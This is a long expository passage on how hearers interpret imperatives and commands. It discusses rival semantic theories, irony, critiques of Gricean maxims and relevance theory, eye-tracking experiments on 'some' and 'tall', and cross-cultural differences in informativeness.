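A speaker who utters an imperative with content *p* commits herself to acting as though *p* is a maximal element of her effective preferences, meaning one with nothing ranked above it.

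Two incompatible contents can't both be maximal, which explains the problem with the rain example. Uttering the imperative creates the commitment, so the speaker has nothing to lie about. Condoravdi and Lauer add that the speaker must think it possible and desirable that she won't need to do anything more to bring *p* about. Without this condition, "Be at the airport at noon!" could be a promise to take the hearer there.

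The push towards action comes from an inference. Suppose a woman says "Close the window!" and clearly isn't going to close it herself. She prefers that it be closed, which will happen only if the hearer decides to close it, so she must also prefer that he decide to, and he can see that this is why she spoke. If he has no control over the outcome, the inference fails and the imperative expresses only a wish. Both can occur in one sentence. In "Have a good trip and get a lot of work done on the train!", the first half is a wish, but the second sounds like an exhortation because how much he works is up to him.

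Other uses require more assumptions. For a permission, the hearer must want *p* and the speaker must previously have ranked something incompatible above it, so that her imperative signals a change. A parent who gives in may keep the old wish at a lower rank, which is why he can add "I wish you wouldn't" but not "I don't want you to." Offers need an unspoken "if you like". Disinterested advice needs a new principle, "cooperation by default": a speaker who doesn't care either way adds the hearer's goal to the bottom of her own ranking. If nothing there competes with that goal, it counts as maximal, and she can use an imperative to tell him which train to take. This principle assumes more cooperation than Grice's, which required only a common immediate aim.

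Kaufmann's *Interpreting Imperatives* explains advice more easily. On her analysis, which Condoravdi and Lauer set out before criticising it, an imperative is a kind of "must" or "should" statement. A lecturer who says "The assignment must be in my mailbox by noon" is creating a duty rather than reporting one, and imperatives are always used in this way. The standard behind the "should" varies, and can be the speaker's orders, the speaker's wishes or the hearer's own goals. As advice, "Take that train" means roughly that you should take it, given that you want to get to San Francisco.

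Kaufmann needs several conditions to stop an imperative from being an ordinary report. The speaker must be an authority on the relevant facts and on the standard, regard both outcomes as possible, and endorse the standard as a guide to action. Condoravdi and Lauer argue that authority prevents a speaker from being mistaken but not from lying. Kaufmann answers that people can be insincere with imperatives when they give misleading advice. Condoravdi and Lauer reply that if B wants to keep A away from San Francisco and says "Take the southbound train," he has misled A by implying that the train goes there, but the imperative itself isn't a lie.

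They also object that if the standard can be the speaker's wishes, it should also be able to be her plans, and then imperatives could be promises. In their view, no version of the endorsement condition accounts for the parent who gives in reluctantly. Although they argue for a rival theory, they call Kaufmann's the most successful existing account of the variety of uses. The choice between the two theories depends partly on whether disinterested advice or reluctant permission seems the more central case.

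### "Come one step closer and I'll shoot"

Adding a second clause can turn an imperative into something like an "if" sentence. Scontras and Gibson (2011) give the example "Study hard and you will pass the class", which amounts to "If you study hard, you will pass the class." A teacher who says this still seems to be urging the student to study. But a gunman who says "Come one step closer and I'll shoot" is urging the hearer *not* to do what the imperative describes.

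The relevance theorist Billy Clark discussed "pseudo-imperatives" in a 1993 paper, which The Independent's *Ivory Towers* column quoted at some length. Clark kept Wilson and Sperber's account of what the imperative means. The hearer has to use context and relevance to decide how desirable the state of affairs is supposed to be, and from whose point of view.

This works well for "Come closer and I'll give you £5", where the speaker wants the hearer closer and offers money as an inducement. It also works for "Be off or I'll push you downstairs", since "or" makes the push a consequence of staying. A relevance theorist could say that the gunman presents the step as something the hearer may want to take, then names a consequence that makes it unattractive. Another of Clark's examples, "Open the Guardian and you'll find three misprints on every page", is harder to explain this way, because neither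 the speaker nor the hearer has to want the newspaper opened.

"Miss this train and you'll never get there on time" uses an imperative for something nobody wants. According to the column, it belongs to a separate class with elements of both imperatives and conditionals. This is a serious drawback, since much of the appeal of Wilson and Sperber's view was that one meaning would cover every case.

Scontras and Gibson describe a rival account by the linguist Chung-hye Han, who held that the first clause is a defective imperative. On this account, the clause lacks the grammatical feature that makes an ordinary imperative directive, and the second clause applies only to situations in which the first comes true. This explains why the gunman isn't telling anyone to take the step. It doesn't directly explain the teacher's encouragement, but the student presumably wants to pass, so he can work out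 that he had better study. However, the account requires two kinds of imperative that look the same in English. Condoravdi and Lauer's rule would also need some exception here, because as it stands the gunman would be committed to wanting the step.

### Ironic orders

Sperber and Wilson explain irony as a kind of echo. An ironic speaker repeats or imitates a thought that she attributes to someone else, or to people in general, and shows that she finds it ridiculous. If a friend promised sunshine and it is pouring, "Lovely weather" echoes his promise.

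Suppose the manager walks past her colleague's desk and sees that he has deleted thirty of the forty drafts. "Sure, delete everything, why don't you," she says. He takes the imperative to present deleting everything as desirable to someone. It can't be desirable to her, because she looks appalled and he now remembers that she needs some of those drafts. But it would seem desirable to someone who was deleting one draft after another. So he infers that she is echoing the thought his behaviour suggests and mocking it. He concludes that he shouldn't have deleted the thirty and must leave the other ten alone.

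Grice's view that irony conveys the opposite of the words explains only part of this. The opposite of "delete everything" might be "don't delete everything", but the manager's main point is a complaint about what he has already done.

Ausensi and Buchczyk (2026), in *Exploring Rhetorical Imperatives in Catalan and German*, studied sentences of this type. In their main example, a friend who is busy on the phone accidentally steps on the speaker's foot, and she says the Catalan equivalent of "Step on me, why don't you!" He can answer "Oh, I'm sorry!" but not "I accept the order." The act has usually happened already, and it needn't have been deliberate. Ausensi and Buchczyk think such a remark is possible because the act breaches a norm that both people tacitly share, here that they don't step on each other's feet. The breach can also be a failure to act, as in "Oh sure, don't say hi or anything!"

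Accidents are somewhat hard for the echoic account to explain, since the friend never thought that anybody wanted her foot trodden on. Its defenders have to say that a speaker can echo a thought when someone merely acts as if he had it. On the rival pretence account, which Vance (2012) also assesses in *An Evaluative Review of the Pragmatics of Irony*, she would be pretending to be someone who gives that silly order, so his thoughts wouldn't matter. Condoravdi and Lauer also have to assume that only words uttered in earnest commit the speaker to a preference.

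### Cues that tell a hearer not to act

The clearest cue that an imperative is ironic is an explicit denial. "I don't want you to" sounds odd after a sincere imperative but natural after an ironic one, so a hearer who is told both can be fairly sure that the imperative was a joke. A speaker who adds "I wish you wouldn't" instead is still giving permission, though grudgingly.

An imperative is usually not a command when the hearer can't control the outcome. A patient can't decide to be well by Friday, so he can't carry out "Get well soon" as an order. But hearers can also take such an imperative as a command to do something they can control. "Be the best in the class" sounds like an order to work hard, so someone who says it only as a hope may put more pressure on a child than she meant to.

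If the act has already happened, the speaker is probably complaining. This cue is less reliable when the act can be repeated or is only half done. German speakers can say "Eat the whole portion, why don't you!" to a friend who is finishing the shared potatoes, even though he could still eat the last one. Ausensi and Buchczyk also discuss a speaker who tells an annoying friend with a coughing fit to go and die now, to top things off, when the friend has only coughed so far.

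An imperative followed by "and" and an unpleasant consequence is usually a warning, but the hearer has to know whether the consequence is unpleasant. "Come closer and I'll kiss you" may be a threat or an invitation. If "or" introduces the unpleasant consequence, it gives the hearer a reason to comply. Adding "if you like" is a fairly reliable sign of an offer among equals, but an employee whose boss says "Come and see me at four, if you like" is probably expected to go.

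Tone and small words are least dependable when they occur alone. Ausensi and Buchczyk found that ironic imperatives in Catalan sound odd without an interjection such as *vinga*, and that a bare "Break it!" in German works as irony if the speaker rolls her eyes. But a judo instructor can use the same Catalan interjections when he sincerely tells a student to attack him. They conclude that such particles reinforce an ironic reading but don't trigger it. A written message also lacks the eye-rolling and falling intonation. If the manager had typed "Sure, delete everything" from another office, her colleague would have had little evidence of irony except his knowledge that she needed some of the drafts. Without that knowledge, he should have asked her before deleting the last ten.

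## Whether the maxims and the relevance principle predict anything

If someone clearing the breakfast table asks for the butter and cheese to go in the fridge, her hearer may conclude that she doesn't want the eggs in there, since she could easily have mentioned them. But when someone phones to ask for milk and doesn't mention bringing it into the flat, nobody concludes that she wants it left outside. The first hearer assumes that what the speaker left out is unwanted, while the second assumes it was too obvious to mention, and either explanation would also fit the other request.

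To predict an interpretation, a theory has to rule out the rival interpretations before anyone knows which is correct. Critics argue that Grice's maxims and the principle of relevance generally fail to do this, because they can justify opposite readings of the same words. On their view, a theorist who seems to derive the right reading has picked the argument that leads to it.

### Entering a house and breaking a finger

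Horn explains two similar examples by different principles. "He entered a house" suggests that the house wasn't his own. Horn explains this by his Q principle, under which the speaker would have said "his house" if she had meant it. "He broke a finger" suggests that the finger was his own. Horn explains this by his R principle, under which she didn't need to state something so obvious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics ask why Q doesn't predict that he broke someone else's finger, and why R doesn't predict that he entered his own house.

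Similar commands can also be interpreted differently. Suppose a teacher tells her class, "If you get stuck, raise a hand and ask for help," and before a school trip adds, "If you get lost, knock on a door and ask for help." The students will take "a hand" to mean their own and "a door" to mean someone else's, although in both commands "your" would have been as short as "a" and more specific.

| Order | Reading by Q | Reading by R | What she means |
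|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a hand | Somebody else's hand | Your own hand | Your own hand |
| Knock on a door | Somebody else's door | Your own door | Somebody else's door |

Horn qualified each principle by the other ("given R" and "given Q"), which seems to prevent such clashes but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, makes the definitions circular. The definition of Q refers to R, whose definition refers back to Q, and so on without end. Without the cross-references, the principles conflict again.

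Ranking the principles doesn't solve the problem either. Levinson puts Q first, which makes the finger example hard to explain, while the linguist Yan Huang generally puts R first, which makes the house example hard to explain. Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone suggest treating the principles as simultaneous equations that limit the possible readings without fixing one, but some sets of equations have no solution, and the principles might likewise rule out every reading.

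The pupils understand both orders because they know how people get help. A raised hand attracts the teacher's attention, and a lost child can't knock on his own door. Grice's original principle does better than Horn's here because it refers to the purpose of the exchange, and only one reading of each order serves that purpose.

Often, though, more than one reading would serve the purpose. Suppose a manager writes "Bring a laptop on Friday" to an employee who owns one and can also borrow one from the office. By Q, she doesn't mean his own, because she would then have written "your laptop", but by R she does, because his own is the obvious one to bring. Either laptop would do for the meeting as he understands it, but if she plans to copy client records onto the machine, she may care a lot which one he brings.

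### Davis's case against the maxims

The philosopher Wayne Davis, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on implicature, thinks this problem affects Grice's whole theory. In the standard example, we infer "not all" from "Some athletes smoke" because the speaker didn't make the stronger statement "All athletes smoke". But "Several athletes smoke" is also stronger, and hardly anyone who says "some" means to deny "several". "Some but not all athletes smoke" is stronger too, and the same reasoning would lead us to conclude that they all do.

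The argument about the ten boxes can go wrong in the same way:

1. She has told me to move some of the boxes.
2. "Move some but not all of the boxes" would have been stronger. If she wanted any left behind, our purpose would have required her to say so.
3. So she isn't asking me to leave any.
4. She has a preference, one way or the other, about whether any boxes stay.
5. So she wants me to move all ten.

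A Gricean can object that the longer sentence takes more effort, which may explain why she didn't use it. This objection doesn't apply to "Move three of the boxes", which is as short as what she said. If "three" means at least three, the hearer can conclude by the same steps that she wants him to move only one or two. He can avoid this conclusion by denying that she has any preference about a third box, but the maxims give him no grounds for denying that while accepting that she has a preference about the tenth.

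Davis also objects to Grice's requirement that a cooperative speaker *must* believe what she implicates. A speaker who says "I ate some of the cookies" may be conveying that she didn't eat them all, that she doesn't know whether she did, or, by understatement, that she ate every one. Any of these could be a proper contribution to the conversation. Speakers also have other aims, such as being polite or amusing, which can outweigh the maxims. The reasoning that is supposed to produce an implicature is just as available where no such implicature exists, so Davis concludes that it can't be what produces the implicature.

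His alternative distinguishes what a speaker implicates from what a sentence implicates. What a speaker implicates depends on what she intends to convey. Hearers work this out as they work out other intentions, from her habits, her tone, similar past occasions, or her answer when they ask. A sentence has an implicature when speakers customarily use sentences of that form to convey it. People learn these customs with the rest of the language, and they can be irregular, just as English has "tall, taller" but "good, better". On this view, we shouldn't expect a general principle to explain why "some" implies the denial of "all" but not of "several".

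This accounts for the irregularities better than Horn's principles do, but it doesn't predict much about new sentences. English has no obvious custom about whose laptop "Bring a laptop" refers to, so the employee has to rely on what he knows about his manager. Davis accepts that hearers can use the cooperative principle as part of their evidence, because people usually cooperate. He denies only that the principle creates the implicature or is enough to identify it.

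### A test of justification

Defenders of Grice can reply that he required only that an argument could replace the hearer's intuition, and never offered a method for finding implicatures. Michael Blome-Tillmann treats the possibility of such an argument as a criterion for conversational implicatures, rather than a way of predicting or explaining them. Davis answers that a criterion is not much use if it accepts implicatures that don't exist and rejects ones that do.

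Kasmirli (2016), in *Conversational Implicature*, distinguishes what makes an implicature exist from how a hearer recovers it, two questions that theorists often conflate. She first tries to defend Grice by reading his framework as a set of norms for implicating, which speakers and hearers can fail to follow. She then argues that this defense fails because the norms can't be made independent of the particular speaker. She instead gives the speaker's intentions a direct role, drops the requirement that an implicature can be worked out, and concludes that general principles have "at best a limited role" in explaining implicature.

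Asking for an argument does rule out some readings. An employee can't construct a sensible argument from "Bring a laptop" for bringing a tennis racket on Friday, but he can construct one for bringing either laptop. The test can therefore show that he was reasonable, which matters if someone blames him later, but not that he was right.

### No common measure for effect and effort

Relevance theory has only one notion, relevance, but a conflict like the one between principles can still arise within it. Relevance has two parts, effect and effort, and a hearer may have to trade one against the other. The host's three answers to Mary about dinner were easy to rank because each comparison changed only one factor. "Chicken" gave her more information than "meat", and the answer with the sum gave her the same information as "chicken" but took more work to understand.

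If effect and effort both differ between readings, the theory needs a rule for combining them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the colleague told to clean up the project folder gets 6 units of effect for 2 of effort if he takes the command to mean hiding the clutter, and 10 for 5 if he takes it to mean also putting every file in the same format. The first reading has the higher ratio of effect to effort (3 against 2), but the second has the larger surplus of effect over effort (5 against 4).

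Sperber and Wilson have sometimes described efficient thinking in terms of the ratio of effects to mental effort, but nobody can calculate it. Effort has no agreed unit and might be measured in time, energy or steps of reasoning. Effects are no easier to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature* point out that if Barb's remark about work implies that she isn't going to the party, it also implies that she won't be there between ten and eleven, or between ten and half past eleven, and so on indefinitely. Sperber and Wilson accept that relevance can't be measured this way.

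They don't think hearers calculate such ratios, however, because a hearer stops at the first reading that is relevant enough. This removes the need for a ratio, but the theory must now specify how much relevance is enough. Otherwise a theorist can explain why the colleague stopped at hiding the clutter by saying that this satisfied him, or why he went on to change the file formats by saying that he expected more.

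The definition of optimal relevance also allows for the speaker's preferences, which makes it even harder to test. The colleague might argue that the manager would have written "delete" if she had wanted the drafts deleted, because that would have been easier to understand, but she may have preferred not to put that instruction in writing.

### What relevance theory can predict

Defenders of relevance theory claim that it predicts how an interpretation will change with the situation. Noveck and Sperber, in *The why and how of experimental pragmatics*, imagine that Jane tells Henry, "Some of the guests have arrived." In one version, they have agreed that he will fetch the dessert as soon as guests begin to arrive, so he leaves at once, and it doesn't matter to him whether one guest has come or all of them. In another, he is cooking. He takes her to mean that he should bring out the finger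 food, and understands "some" as fewer than all, because if everyone had come he would need to put the fish in the oven.

Henry's case is useful for commands because he has to act on what Jane says. A theorist who knows their plans can predict the difference in advance. But the case is imaginary, and Noveck and Sperber themselves warn that intuitions about imaginary remarks are educated guesses about how people would understand them. The warning also applies to the critics' examples of the house and the finger.

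For *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber asked strangers in France for the time. "Do you have the time please?" is a request in the form of a question, and the stranger has to decide how precise to be. The paper argues that people round 3:08 to 3:10 partly for the hearer's benefit, because a round figure is easier to process and usually just as useful.

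They didn't check the strangers' watches. If nobody rounded, about 20% of answers would be multiples of five by chance, so they estimated the percentage of rounders as

(percentage of answers in multiples of five − 20) / 80.

The first experiment, with male science students, compared people wearing analogue watches with people wearing digital ones, who could read out the exact time. In the second, the person asking either just asked the time or also held up a watch and said it was going wrong. In the third, the person asking mentioned an appointment that was either close or some way off. The last two rounding figures below come from applying the formula to the published percentages.

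| Situation | People | Answers in multiples of five | Estimated rounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue watch | 49 | 98% | 97% |
| Digital watch | 38 | 65.8% | 57% |
| Plain request | 44 | 95.5% | 94% |
| Asker is setting a watch | 42 | 59.5% | 49% |
| Appointment some way off | 40 | 97.5% | 97% |
| Appointment close | 59 | 79.7% | 75% |

The second and third experiments show that people adapt their answers to what the asker needs, even when they have to infer the need from the time of an appointment. Relevance theory predicts this, but Grice's maxim of Quantity also requires speakers to give as much information as the purpose of the conversation calls for. Van der Henst and colleagues mainly wanted to refute the view that speakers aim at strict truthfulness, and they acknowledge that Grice tolerated some inexactness.

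The first experiment separates the theories better. If rounding were only a tolerable lapse from the truth, people with digital watches would have no reason to make the extra effort to round, yet over half of them did. Habit could also explain the rounding, and that explanation would fit Davis's view. People who grew up hearing "ten past three" may say it without thinking about the hearer.

*Testing the cognitive and communicative principles of relevance* (Van der Henst and Sperber, 2004) describes a reasoning experiment in which people read two premises and said what, if anything, followed from them. From "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C", it follows that A is taller than C. From "A is taller than B" and "A is taller than C", nothing follows about which of B and C is taller, and some people answer that nothing follows at all. Strictly, they are wrong, because one can always combine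 the premises into a single statement. Van der Henst and Sperber suggest that these people mean nothing *relevant* follows, since the problem led them to expect a conclusion about B and C.

In *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) claim to give a "general and predictive explanation" of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people choose the evidence they would need to test an "if" rule. Later experimenters varied how easily a reading of the rule came to mind, or how much followed from it, to see whether people's choices changed as the theory predicts.

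These studies counter the claim that relevance theory can't predict anything. An experimenter can hold effort steady, raise the effect, and predict which way people will shift. But she also has to assume what people expect from the task, and Van der Henst and Sperber accept that a general theory can be tested only together with such assumptions. We also can't infer what any one person will do from a prediction that fewer people will round.

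### Acting on a reading before knowing if it is right

The critics are therefore only partly right. Given the purpose of an exchange, both theories rule out many readings, and relevance theory can predict how a change of purpose will alter an interpretation. But neither can reliably pick one reading when several would serve the purpose. Engineers have the same problem. The computer scientist Robert Frederking complained that the maxims were too vague to build into a program, and language models prompted to look for broken maxims may mark almost all of them as broken.

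This matters less to someone explaining a past conversation, because he usually has evidence of what the speaker meant and needs only to work out how her words conveyed it. Kasmirli illustrates the difference with a perjury case. In 1966 lawyers questioned the film producer Samuel Bronston under oath about his company's bankruptcy. Asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, he replied that the company had had one for about six months, in Zurich. The lawyer took him to mean that he hadn't had one himself, and moved on. Bronston had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years.

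By the time of the trial, the jurors knew about Geneva and could see how the answer had misled the lawyer. They convicted Bronston, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1973, holding that the questioner was responsible for challenging an answer that didn't respond to the question. During the questioning, the lawyer had to decide immediately whether to ask again, using only the answer and its context.

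Like the lawyer, the employee packing his bag on Thursday night can find a good argument for whichever laptop he thinks of first. His argument is little evidence that the manager meant that laptop, because the employee could have found an equally good argument for the other one.

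## Experiments in which people carry out spoken instructions

People often interpret a spoken instruction within a few seconds, because they start looking for the thing the speaker means before she has finished naming it. Psychologists use this habit to find out when a hearer draws an inference. They put objects or pictures in front of him, play or read out an instruction, and record where he looks as he hears each word.

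Planning an eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds, so experimenters can match each look to the words the hearer had heard when he began planning it. They also change the display to control what he can know at each word. Sedivy, Tanenhaus and colleagues (1999), in *Achieving incremental semantic interpretation through contextual representation*, describe an earlier experiment in which people heard "Touch the plain red square". When only one of four blocks was plain, they could identify it on hearing "plain". When all four were plain and two were red, they had to wait for "square". They generally looked at the right block within half a second of the start of the word that identified it.

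Earlier researchers had timed people as they judged sentences like "Some elephants are mammals". Those who called it false, because they took "some" to exclude "all", were slower than those who called it true. But they may have spent the extra time checking whether any elephants aren't mammals, rather than making the inference. Tracking people's gaze as they follow instructions avoids this problem, since they don't have to judge whether a sentence is true.

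### Pointing to the girl with some of the socks

Huang and Snedeker (2009), in *Online interpretation of scalar quantifiers*, ran three experiments, each with twenty Harvard students. Each student sat in front of pictures of two boys and two girls while the experimenter told a story about a football coach and put two socks next to Judy, two next to a boy, and three soccer balls next to Cheryl. A recorded voice then said, "Point to the girl that has some of the socks."

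When the student hears "girl", he can rule out the boys. When he hears "some", he can pick out Judy only if he infers "not all". Cheryl has all the soccer balls, so if he takes "some" to be compatible with "all", the speaker may be about to say "some of the soccer balls" and mean Cheryl. The sound "soc-" doesn't help, because "socks" and "soccer balls" both begin with it, so only the end of the word identifies Judy for certain.

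Other commands replaced "some" with "all", "two" or "three", which rule out one of the girls without any inference (assuming that "two" means exactly two). The table shows the time people spent looking at the right girl as a percentage of the time they spent looking at either girl, from the start of "some" or its replacement until just before the end of the noun. A figure of 50% means no preference.

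| | "some" | "two" | "three" | "all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 48% | 68% | 59% | 66% |
| Second experiment | 45% | 66% | 72% | 72% |

The low figure for "three" in the first experiment is probably due to odd wording, since people don't usually say "three of the soccer balls" when there are only three. The second experiment added a fourth ball, and people then favoured the right girl about 400 milliseconds after the start of "two", "three" or "all", but only about 800 milliseconds after the start of "some". Huang and Snedeker (2011) again reported a lag of about 800 milliseconds.

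The students could evidently draw the inference. When Huang and Snedeker asked twelve other people to complete "Point to the girl that has some of the…", they always named the socks.

The delay might instead have occurred if "some" had two separate meanings and hearers had to choose between them. The third experiment tested this by sometimes giving the other girl nothing, so that either meaning would pick out the right girl. People then looked at the right girl 87% of the time, compared with 45% when the other girl had a full set of something else. So they understood "some" quickly and were slow only when they needed the meaning "not all" to identify her.

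### How the delay disappeared

In *"Some," and possibly all, scalar inferences are not delayed*, Grodner, Klein and colleagues (2010) thought that details of the design had slowed people down. They tested 25 people from the University of Rochester community and later excluded one for slow responses. The screen showed three boys and three girls. One girl might have all four balloons, another two of the four balls, and the third nothing. The instruction was "Click on the girl who has summa the balls," with "some of" run together as people often say it.

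People began to look more at the right girl 200 to 300 milliseconds after the start of "summa", just as early as for "alla" and "nunna". That is about as early as any word can affect gaze. The statistical comparison favoured equal speed for "summa" and "alla" by about 20 to 1 over a deliberately vague alternative that allowed "alla" to be faster by any amount.

The two designs differed in several ways:

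| | Huang and Snedeker | Grodner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | "some of" | "summa" |
| Number words | In half the commands | In none |
| Size of each set | The story gave no numbers | A voice first announced, for example, "four balls, four planets, and four balloons" |
| What counted as a preference | Looking at the right girl more than half the time | Looking at her more than just before "summa" |

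The pronunciation "summa" could matter because it signals early that "of" is coming, and "some of" suggests "not all" more strongly than "some" does. Grodner and colleagues cite an experiment by Judith Degen and others with a virtual gumball machine. When all thirteen gumballs had dropped, people nearly always accepted "You got some gumballs" but often rejected "You got some of the gumballs". Number words could matter because "two of the socks" is a more natural way to describe two socks than "some of the socks". Announcing the totals may remind hearers that the speaker could have said "all".

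Grodner and colleagues didn't test these differences one by one, which they said would take dozens of experiments. Huang and Snedeker tested two of them in *Some inferences still take time* (2018). They first played "summa" to forty students but also used number words and other descriptions in half the commands, and the delay came back. When the other girl had a full set, people looked at the correct girl 44% of the time after "summa", compared with 57% after "alla".

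They then varied pronunciation and number words separately with eighty students. When other commands used number words, people looked at the right girl 50% of the time after "some" and 62% after "all". When all the commands used words like "some" and "all", the figures were 55% and 58%, and the difference was no longer reliable. Pronunciation didn't affect the gap. But the gap narrowed partly because people were slower with "all", and "some" still lagged by ten points once people heard the end of the noun, so the delay hadn't completely disappeared.

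Number words therefore matter, but the reason is less clear. Huang and Snedeker think that when the commands are predictable, people describe the pictures to themselves in advance. Someone who has already thought of Judy as "the girl with some of the socks" can match the words he hears to that description without inferring anything at that moment. Degen and Michael Tanenhaus think that number words make "some" an unnatural description of a small set, which slows hearers down. Huang and Snedeker's results favour their own explanation, because predictability didn't change how natural people thought "some" was but did make speakers' own descriptions less varied.

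There is also some evidence against this explanation. If people had learned during the experiment to label the girls in advance, the early preference should have grown with practice, but in the 2010 experiment it was stronger in the first half (60%) than in the second (53%). Degen and Tanenhaus had also found that people interpreted "some" as fast as "all", even with number words, if the display made the contrast between the sets obvious. Schwarz, Bill and Romoli describe the results from this method as mixed.

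The timing doesn't decide between Levinson, who thought hearers infer "not all" by default, and relevance theorists, who think they do so only when the context calls for it. Grodner and colleagues point out that a default inference might take a while to affect behaviour, and an inference that depends on context might come at once. They think reading times are better evidence. People read "some" more slowly where the context supports "not all" than where it doesn't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they always drew the inference and then sometimes had to withdraw it.

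### Finding a girl and moving some boxes

These experiments use commands, but "some" is used differently in them than in "Move some of the boxes". The student has to point to one girl, and "some" helps him work out which. He doesn't have to decide how much to do, or whether the speaker would mind if he did more, so the sock experiments don't test the assumption about the speaker's preferences that the hearer needed in the boxes example. On the classical Gricean view, an inference inside a description like "the girl that has some of the socks" isn't a scalar implicature. Huang and Snedeker acknowledge this but still call it one, partly because people seem to process both kinds of sentence in the same way.

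The end of the noun also identifies the right girl. A student who never infers "not all" will still point to Judy once he hears "socks", and in the first experiment nobody chose the wrong girl. Gaze can therefore show when a hearer uses an inference, but not what he would do with only the inference to go on, as when he is told to move some of the boxes and no later word tells him how many to leave.

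The helper may also have to act quickly. In an experiment by Lewis Bott and Ira Noveck, which Grodner and colleagues describe, people who had to judge sentences within 900 milliseconds took "some" literally, as "some and possibly all", more often than people who had three seconds. If the same is true of orders, a hurried helper told to carry some of the boxes is more likely to clear the whole hall. But the experiment used statements, and a helper carrying boxes has time to think before he reaches the last one.

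### Picking up the tall glass

Hearers draw a related inference from adjectives. If there is only one glass on a table, "Pick up the glass" is enough. When told "Pick up the tall glass," a hearer who assumes that the speaker is saying no more than she needs to can expect a shorter glass nearby.

Sedivy and colleagues tested, with real objects, whether listeners take an adjective as a sign that the speaker is distinguishing between two things of the same kind. In one experiment, twelve Rochester students sat in front of a pink comb, a yellow comb, a yellow bowl and a metal knife. After "Touch the pink comb", they heard either "Now touch the yellow comb" or "Now touch the yellow bowl". When the speaker didn't stress "yellow", they looked at the comb an average of 281 milliseconds after the noun began, and at the bowl after 459 milliseconds. Stressing "yellow" made no reliable difference. But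 the first instruction may have drawn attention to the combs, so this result alone is weak evidence.

Their experiment with "Pick up the tall glass" avoided this problem by testing the first instruction people heard for each display. It involved 24 people and 20 sets of objects. The glass set contained a glass, a taller pitcher, an unrelated object, and either a shorter glass or another irrelevant object, such as a file folder. The first glass was either clearly tall or so ordinary that most people in an earlier survey would have called it just "a glass". The averages below cover all 20 sets, with "glass" and "pitcher" standing for the corresponding objects in each.

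| | Shorter glass present | No other glass |
|---|---|---|
| Time to look at a clearly tall glass | 538 ms | 556 ms |
| Time to look at an ordinary glass | 554 ms | 690 ms |
| Trials with a look at the pitcher, clearly tall glass | 20% | 35% |
| Trials with a look at the pitcher, ordinary glass | 16% | 52% |

The pitcher was the tallest thing there, so people who heard "tall" had a reason to look at it. They looked at it much less often when there were two glasses, because the second glass better explained why the speaker had said "tall". Having two glasses also made it matter less whether the requested glass was a good example of a tall one. This effect was clearer in the looks at the pitcher than in the times, where it was only marginally reliable.

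Sedivy and colleagues designed the experiment so that people couldn't learn the pattern during it. Some displays contained a contrasting pair, such as a square box and a rectangular one, but the instruction was about something else, such as a square block. People must therefore have had the expectation before the experiment began.

Hearers might treat an adjective as a sign of a contrasting object merely out of habit. Adjectives often go with pairs of similar things, and hearers could learn that association without considering why the speaker chose her words. To test this, Daniel Grodner and Julie Sedivy told some hearers that the speaker was unreliable. These hearers did not treat the adjective as a sign of a contrasting object. The warning shouldn't have made a difference if the effect came from the association alone.

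Both theories can explain this. On Grice's account, the hearer stops presuming that the speaker is following the maxims, and in relevance theory, the hearer expects less from a speaker who chooses her words badly. The finding also supports the earlier point that a wordy speaker's long phrasing is weak evidence that her request is unusual. People outside a laboratory rarely get a warning, so they have to learn what a speaker is like from her earlier requests, as people do when they build with blocks for a speaker who means only what she says.

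### More description than the hearer needs

The inference from "tall" is reliable only to the extent that speakers don't add words for no reason. Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006), in *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?*, tested this presumption in three experiments. In the first, people described things for somebody else and gave more description than necessary almost a third of the time. In the second, listeners rated over-long descriptions no worse than concise ones. In the third, over-long descriptions triggered eye movements that Engelhardt and colleagues interpreted as signs of confusion. They concluded that people are "only moderately Gricean".

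The confusion may have more to do with grammar than with Grice's principle. Suppose there is one cup, already on a tray, and the hearer is told "Put the cup on the tray in the sink". "Put" needs a destination, and "on the tray" is the first phrase that could name one, so he may look for a place on a tray before he hears "in the sink". Engelhardt and colleagues favoured an explanation of this kind, in which hearers use a simple rule to form a first grammatical analysis. If there were two cups, he would have a reason to take "on the tray" as part of the description of the cup. Sedivy and colleagues report that an earlier gaze study found no sign of difficulty with a temporarily ambiguous instruction when the display gave people a reason for the longer description.

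This also explains how extra words could briefly confuse listeners without leading them to rate the instructions lower. A hearer who puts the cup in the sink a moment late has still done what the speaker wanted, and may not remember hesitating.

Davies and Katsos disputed the result in *Are speakers and listeners 'only moderately Gricean'?* (2013). They reported that speakers and hearers are sensitive to too much information as well as too little, and attributed the earlier finding to pragmatic factors. In a 2010 paper, they had noted that speakers seldom over-describe when there are few objects and the differences between them are clear. The original team replied in *Are listeners 'fully' Gricean?* that they had never claimed people were completely insensitive to Quantity. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much people mind extra words, and in which situations.

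Someone following an instruction can infer more from an adjective if speakers rarely add unnecessary ones. Suppose a host calls from the next room, "Bring me the tall glass from the cupboard," and her guest thinks it equally likely that the cupboard holds one glass or two. If she always says "tall" when there are two glasses, and a third of the time when there is one, hearing the word raises the chance that there are two from 50% to 75%. If she says "tall" only one time in twenty when there is one glass, the chance rises to about 95%. So if he opens the cupboard and sees a single glass of medium height, he should check for a taller one before bringing it to her.

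## How speakers and hearers differ, in recorded talk and across cultures

A guest who hears "the tall glass" can infer more if the host seldom wastes words, so he needs to know something about how she talks. Her way of talking comes partly from the community she grew up in, and some communities seem to talk in ways that Grice's maxims don't fit.

### Withholding information in Madagascar

The linguistic anthropologist Elinor Ochs Keenan did fieldwork in a small community on Madagascar's southern central plateau. In 1976 she argued that Malagasy speakers don't observe the maxim of Quantity. They "regularly provide less information than is required", she wrote, even when they have it. Prince's *Grice and Universality* (1982) examines two of her examples.

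In one of Keenan's Malagasy examples, someone asks, "Where is your mother?" and hears, "She is either in the house or at the market." The answer is as vague as "Somewhere in the South of France", from which Grice's traveller concluded that the speaker didn't know the town. Keenan reports that a Malagasy hearer doesn't usually conclude that the speaker lacks the information. People there seek out news that isn't yet public, and anyone who has some gains a little prestige by keeping it to themselves.

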